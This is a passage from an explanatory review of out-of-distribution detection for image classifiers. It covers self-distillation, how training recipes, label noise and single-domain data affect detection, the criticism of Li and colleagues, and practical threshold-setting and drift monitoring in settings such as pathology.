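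On CIFAR-10, PL-KD with LogitGap has a lower FPR95 than the standard network with the energy score, by 30 points on Tiny ImageNet and 32 points on CIFAR-100 photographs. Tuning is unlikely to explain gains this large, but it could more easily explain a one-point gain on CIFAR-100. The best temperature also varies so much between datasets that an operator without unfamiliar images to tune on may get worse results than these.

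The 100-epoch comparison also put RankOOD at a disadvantage, because Denipitiyage and colleagues originally trained it for 500 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and 300 on ImageNet-200. With RankOOD's own score, its near-OOD FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 52.6% in the original paper and 62.1% in the 100-epoch comparison. Against RankOOD's published results, PL-KD is 1.6 points better on CIFAR-10, half a point worse on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 points worse on ImageNet-200. PL-KD has a clearer advantage in ID accuracy, which is 1.4 to 2.3 points higher on all three datasets.

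### A simpler network

In *Simplification Is All You Need against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Hou and colleagues (2025) give a different reason why distillation helps. They attribute overconfidence on unfamiliar images to unnecessarily complex networks, and argue that distillation reduces a model's capacity, roughly the range of functions it can represent. They report that removing some ReLU operations, which makes the network closer to linear, helps further, and that both changes can improve existing detectors.

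This account does not directly apply to self-distillation, where the student has the same design and the same number of weights as its teacher. Lower confidence improves detection only if confidence falls more for foxes than for dogs. And removing ReLUs can't eliminate the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for images far from the training data, since the logits of a purely linear network also grow without limit.

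A student can still learn a simpler function than its teacher with the same number of weights. Denipitiyage and colleagues build on a 2020 proof by Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett that self-distillation dampens the parts of a network's output that vary fastest. Their own model has a similar effect. In the three-class example, the student keeps 81% of the part of the logits that dog and wolf share but only 75% of the difference between them, so the resemblance between dogs and wolves becomes relatively stronger. In this model, the same change simplifies the output and makes the order of the other classes clearer, so the accounts may conflict less than they seem to.

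Furlanello and colleagues' scrambled teachers could help to separate the two accounts, because their targets are just as soft but put the other classes in no meaningful order. The original experiment measured only accuracy. If students of scrambled teachers also detected unfamiliar images better on CIFAR-10, the order of the other classes could not be the main cause of the gain.

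## Whether benchmark gains carry over to deployment

The gains from self-distillation come from networks trained on clean labels and varied images with one standard recipe. A deployed network may differ in all three respects. Three 2026 studies each changed one of these conditions, and each found networks that classify familiar images well but detect unfamiliar ones poorly.

### More accurate networks that detect worse

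Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Some recipes altered the pictures and some used contrastive learning. Others used adversarial training, which shows the network pictures deliberately changed to fool it, or combined many techniques to raise accuracy. The eight OOD sets ranged from near-OOD images to handwritten digits and artificial patterns. The table gives the AUROC for a few of the networks, in percent, averaged over all 21 detectors and all the test sets.

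| Training recipe | ID accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial training | 56.2 | 74.5 |
| Ordinary training | 75.9 | 88.9 |
| AugMix (blends altered copies of one picture) | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| MixUp (blends two pictures) | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one picture into another) | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| TorchVision 2 (combines several techniques) | 80.9 | 74.3 |

Among networks with accuracy up to the original ResNet-50's 76.2%, the more accurate ones tended to detect out-of-distribution images better, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of these networks had adversarial training, so the trend may not apply to other training recipes. Above 76.2%, the correlation was close to zero (−0.08), but there was a clear difference between kinds of recipe. AugMix did not worsen detection, while all ten recipes designed for high accuracy had a lower average AUROC than ordinary training,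 by 2 to 15 points.

MixUp and CutMix compress the features and narrow the range of the top logits, so familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Both methods also blend the labels of the two images they combine, so the network trains on soft targets, as it does in PSKD, but soft targets alone evidently don't guarantee better detection.

Choosing a suitable detector limits the loss in out-of-distribution detection. SCALE, which rescales the activations, had the best average rank over the 56 networks but did much worse on the high-accuracy ones. GRAM, which checks statistics of the features at several depths, lost only 1.7 points on average relative to the original ResNet-50. The pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of detector alone explained 7%. A ranking of detectors on one standard network is therefore a poor guide for a network trained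 with a different recipe. For such networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend using detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or comparing detectors again on the network itself. Their main results cover only ResNet-50, though a smaller test on vision transformers gave similar results.

### Networks trained on wrong labels

Labels that a company collects cheaply may contain more errors than the standard CIFAR labels, which are fairly clean. In *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared seven training methods designed to cope with wrong labels. They froze each trained network and applied the energy score to unfamiliar images. The table gives the results, in percent, for six of the methods on CIFAR-100 with 50% random label noise.

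| Training method | ID accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3 | 76.1 | 63.9 |
| UNICON | 77.6 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| PSSCL | 77.0 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| DivideMix | 75.6 | 76.8 | 60.4 |
| LongReMix | 75.5 | 76.2 | 72.5 |
| RRL | 74.6 | 47.8 | 56.6 |

ProMix was the most accurate method but scored 12 points below UNICON at detecting far-OOD images. RRL was less than five points behind ProMix in accuracy, yet its near-OOD detection was worse than chance. DivideMix partly replaces doubtful labels with its networks' own predictions, much as self-distillation does, but its far-OOD detection still suffered.

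Results on naturally noisy labels were mixed. On food photographs with labels from the web, RRL had both the highest accuracy (85.0%) and the highest AUROC (97.7%). Across all settings, accuracy and AUROC correlated at about 0.71, so accuracy is still a rough guide to AUROC. Most results come from a single training run, which makes gaps of a few points unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain RRL's 30-point deficit.

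Mao and colleagues blame what they call uncertainty collapse, in which familiar images that the network misclassifies with low confidence get the same scores as unfamiliar ones. With DivideMix, the AUROC for separating misclassified images from OOD images fell from about 71% with clean labels to about 50% with noisy ones, even though the network made fewer mistakes. Their breakdown by confidence is weaker evidence because, for CIFAR-100 at the 50% noise rate, it comes from a network that classified only about 32% of the test images correctly, far below any in the main comparison.

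One attempted fix adds virtual outliers, made from features as in VOS, to the training of PSSCL. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels swapped between particular classes, this raised far-OOD AUROC from 87.5% to 93.7% and accuracy from 93.9% to 94.4%. Near-OOD detection improved less consistently.

### When a flagged image is a mistake

Uncertainty collapse can help as well as harm. If a detector flags a dog that the classifier has called a cat, a benchmark counts a false alarm, but the operator has avoided a wrong label. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that the standard test defines the right response to an image by where the image came from, whether or not the classifier labels it correctly.

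Krumpl and colleagues measured both abilities. Their averages over the 56 networks, as AUROC in percent, show how far apart they can be.

| Score | Correctly from wrongly classified ID images | Correctly classified ID images from OOD images | Wrongly classified ID images from OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8 | 90.7 | 67.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 63.2 | 89.1 | 84.0 |
| GRAM | 50.0 | 89.7 | 89.7 |

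GRAM is the most consistent detector of unfamiliar images here, but it is no better than chance at finding the classifier's mistakes. An operator who replaced MSP with GRAM because of its OOD results would lose most of the protection against wrong labels on familiar images, which are often the larger problem. Running both scores would keep both kinds of protection but would flag more images.

### Networks that have seen one kind of picture

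CIFAR and ImageNet mix animals, vehicles and household objects, but many working classifiers are used on only one kind of image, such as tissue slides, satellite images or photos of parts on a production line. *Beyond the Class Subspace*, from March 2026, covers eight single-domain datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images, rocks and household waste.

In a single-domain collection, the image properties that identify the domain are the same for every class. In a set of colon tissue slides, for example, all the images have similar staining and magnification, so neither helps the network to tell tumour from muscle. Minimising cross-entropy therefore doesn't require the network to respond to them, and weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, shrinks the response. Suppose one of the network's features would have changed by 1 when it received a satellite photograph instead of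 a slide. If training shrinks the corresponding weight to a hundredth of its size, the feature changes by only 0.01.

The Mahalanobis score can magnify small changes in directions where the training features vary little, because it divides each change by the features' usual spread in that direction. But software normally adds a constant to the variances for numerical stability, which limits the magnification. Scores computed from the logits are less able to detect these changes, since the last layer mostly ignores such directions.

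*Beyond the Class Subspace* calls this loss domain-sensitivity collapse and measures it by effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the features vary. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but after training on six kinds of colon tissue, their effective rank was 5.2. The rank was close to the number of classes for six of the eight collections. It was far higher for rocks and household waste, whose pictures vary much more within each class.

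The word "collapse" slightly overstates the damage. In 38 of 40 tests, unfamiliar images still had more activity outside the main class directions than familiar ones, so some of the signal survived. That fits the results for the ordinary networks, where the Mahalanobis score did about twice as well as the energy score.

### What an outside teacher adds

The proposed remedy takes its teacher from outside the domain. DINOv2 is a vision transformer that learned general visual features from a broad collection of pictures without class labels. Its weights stay fixed while the student trains. For each training picture, the method takes the teacher's features $u(x)$, subtracts their overall mean $\mu$, and removes the directions that separate the known classes:

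$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P_{\text{cls}})\,(u(x) - \mu)$$

Here $P_{\text{cls}}$ keeps only the class directions, so $u_{\text{dom}}$ holds what remains, such as style, colour and texture. A small extra output $h$ on the student learns to predict the direction of this remainder:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \cos(h(\Phi(x)),\, u_{\text{dom}}(x))\big]$$

with $\lambda = 1$. To make that prediction, the student has to keep features that the labels alone would let it drop. The operator discards the teacher and the extra output after training, so labelling a picture takes no longer than before.

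The next table shows a ResNet-50's FPR95, averaged over the eight collections, before and after adding the teacher. The study uses the OpenOOD 1.5 definition of FPR95, which is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as unfamiliar.

| Score | Images from another domain | Unknown classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.55 → 13.94 | 70.12 → 59.07 |
| ViM | 26.43 → 15.65 | 70.12 → 60.68 |
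| Energy | 52.69 → 41.73 | 73.92 → 67.48 |
| MSP | 51.31 → 42.18 | 73.01 → 66.72 |
| Mahalanobis on the teacher's own features | 1.09 | 81.21 |

The teacher helped with both kinds of image, and average classification accuracy rose slightly, although it fell by about four points on a set of yoga poses. Unknown classes within the domain are still far too hard to detect. With the Mahalanobis score, a laboratory would have to flag about 591 of every 1,000 familiar slides to catch 95% of unknown tissue types.

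The good results on other domains are also limited evidence about deployment, because most of those images were digits, textures and everyday photographs, which nobody is likely to feed to a tissue classifier by accident. The classifier is more likely to receive a slide from another hospital's scanner, which would differ more subtly from its training images. These averages don't measure how well such slides are detected.

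The last row shows why the outside teacher can't replace the student. It almost never confuses a photograph with a tissue slide, but it separates known from unknown tissue types worse than the student does. Some of the same researchers had predicted such failures. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) proves that if a network learns without labels, and its training task is independent of the features that define the labels, its most compressed representation contains no information about those labels. In the paper's example, a network trained without labels on faces made little use of eyebrows and mouths, so it could not recognise an unfamiliar facial expression. Full independence is rare in practice, but the teacher's 81.21% suggests that partial independence also substantially impairs detection.

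### Why a self-teacher is different

PSKD's teacher learned from the same images and labels as its student, so it can slow the network's loss of features but can't add features the network never learned.

When the student and teacher were both DINOv2 networks with the same pretraining, using the teacher lowered the Mahalanobis FPR95 on other domains only from 22.30% to 21.46%. The researchers suggest that the two networks were too alike for the teacher to add much.

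A self-teacher is more likely to help if training starts from a broadly pretrained network. The same study found that effective rank falls and FPR95 tends to rise as a DINOv2 network is fine-tuned on a single domain. A very early version of that network would still have many of its general features, so it could act almost as an outside teacher. For this to work, PSKD would have to select that version, and its pseudo-outliers would have to reveal the lost sensitivity, which they may not do if they are altered copies of the same slides.

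### Do classifiers answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection that applies to nearly every detector covered so far. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an extended version of a position paper, argues that training a classifier only on known classes does not require it to learn what makes an image new. Scores based on logits measure how uncertain the prediction is among the known labels. Scores based on features measure how unusual an image looks in features learned only to tell the known classes apart. Neither measures whether the image comes from a different source.

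A classifier for cats and dogs can label an aeroplane a cat with high confidence if the aeroplane has some feature that the network uses to tell cats from dogs. Likewise, a network that separates cars from trucks may classify a dog as a truck.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10's aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of the test images correctly. The training had not required the network to learn how cats differ from dogs, and when they tested it on dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

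Uncertainty can also make familiar images look unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be uncertain about the label. Logit-based scores separated these ambiguous photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate how much of the error no detector could remove. They treat this "oracle" classifier's errors as irreducible, but a curved boundary might separate images that a linear one cannot. The oracle can also learn to recognise a particular dataset, as Lee and Kang's fitted rules did, so its lead over ordinary detectors partly reflects knowledge that no operator would have.

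Another of the paper's examples is doubtful. Li and colleagues count the "striped" images from the Textures set as unfamiliar, and detectors did no better than chance on them. Contamination may explain part of that failure, since the zebra from Bitterwolf and colleagues' audit is in the "striped" category.

### The case against the usual remedies

Li and colleagues argue that features which reveal one set of training outliers may not reveal others. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, using OpenOOD's training outliers. Detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits. Accuracy on familiar classes under changed conditions fell by more than ten points, so a network trained this way may recognise fewer dogs in fog. The standard results don't show this drop because they report accuracy only on ordinary test images.

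Adding an "anything else" class has the same weakness. One network was trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often accepted hamsters and mice.

Larger networks and more data improve detection slowly. Li and colleagues tested models up to a very large version of DINOv2 with internet-scale pretraining. Even with that model, the oracle's AUROC on a hard set of new classes was more than five points below perfect, and the best ordinary detector did worse than the oracle. Most operators would consider five points a small error, so the gap between the detector and the oracle matters more.

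Modelling how common each kind of familiar image is isn't enough to detect unfamiliar ones reliably. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar inputs are drawn from a bell curve of the same width centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar. Good detection requires comparing how likely an input is under each distribution, but the operator has examples of only the familiar inputs.

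### How practical results answer the objection

The argument proves that detection can fail, but not that it usually does. In Krumpl and colleagues' study, the nearest-neighbour score had an average AUROC of 87.9% over 56 networks, none designed for detection. That average includes easy images such as digits, but a score that measured something irrelevant to detection would not get near it. Three training classes are also an extreme case, because a network that must tell 1,000 classes apart needs many more features, and some of them will help detect a new class.

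Some apparent failures come from flaws in the benchmark, such as the leaked memos that Balachandran found. He considers this finding complementary to Li and colleagues' argument, because a better protocol can fix a faulty benchmark but can't remove a limit that remains on clean data.

The best practical reply to Li and colleagues' criticism comes from pathology. Kahya and colleagues' detector, which outperformed 40 others, needs no classifier trained on the known diagnoses because its features come from models trained to match pathology images with text. By Li and colleagues' standard, it still addresses the wrong question, because it tests only whether a slide resembles something known.

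The 40 competing detectors used the same features, but through a classifier trained on the known diagnoses. This suggests that narrow training does more harm than the question itself. It also supports much of the objection, because the useful features came from outside the classification task. Li and colleagues recommend broad pretraining, though they don't regard it as a full solution. On this evidence, an operator who has a suitable pretrained model stands to gain more from using its features than from slightly improving how a narrow classifier is trained.

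### A threshold from local data

A published FPR95 is measured at a threshold set on images like those in the test. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that the data used for verification and the data met in operation can both differ from the training data. Kahya and colleagues cite Pocevičiūtė's earlier finding that pathology detectors did not generalise well to slides from external sources. A hospital should therefore set the threshold on its own slides, after checking that they show known diagnoses.

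The more familiar slides the hospital uses to set the threshold, the more precisely it can estimate the rate of false flags. If it sets the threshold so that 5% of 200 familiar slides fall below it, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 8%. With 2,000 slides, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%.

An operator can set the detector to accept more or less than 95% of familiar images. In the earlier example of a million images, 1,000 of them unfamiliar, the detector missed 300 at the 95% setting and raised 49,950 false alarms. If accepting 99% of familiar images would cut the false alarms to 9,990 but double the misses to 600, the change would save about 133 reviews for each extra miss. It is worth making only if the operator would rather accept one more miss than do 133 more reviews. This calculation needs a realistic miss rate, and the rates on deliberately hard sets such as Fi-ImageNet-1k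 are much higher than the 30% in this example.

### Watching for drift

A threshold may become unsuitable within months because scanners, cameras and patients change. Suppose the scores of familiar slides follow a bell curve and a new scanner lowers them all by half a standard deviation. The share of familiar slides flagged rises from 5% to about 12.6%. A laboratory that reads 1,000 such slides a week would get about 126 flags instead of 50. Chance would normally move the weekly count by only about 14 either way, so the increase would be obvious at once.

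Someone counting flags wouldn't notice a rare tumour that appears once in 1,000 slides, because it adds at most one flag a week to the total. Single-domain training causes a worse problem, because a network that barely responds to staining or magnification may give normal scores to slides from the new scanner while its accuracy falls. The laboratory therefore also needs a person to check the labels on a random sample of slides, including ones the detector accepted.

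### A safe response to a flag

Operators can't tell from a low score whether an image shows a new class or a familiar one under new conditions. Li and colleagues argue that operators often want a network to cope with changed conditions as well as flag them. A slide from a new scanner may need only recalibration, but a rare tumour needs a pathologist. The default response has to be safe in both cases until someone identifies the cause of the low score.

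The response to flagged images must also fit the time and staff available. A pathologist who can review 60 slides a week can handle the usual 50 flags but not 126, so the laboratory needs a plan for the excess, such as holding those slides back. A car needs an automatic response mild enough that frequent false alarms are tolerable, such as slowing gradually while other sensors check the road.
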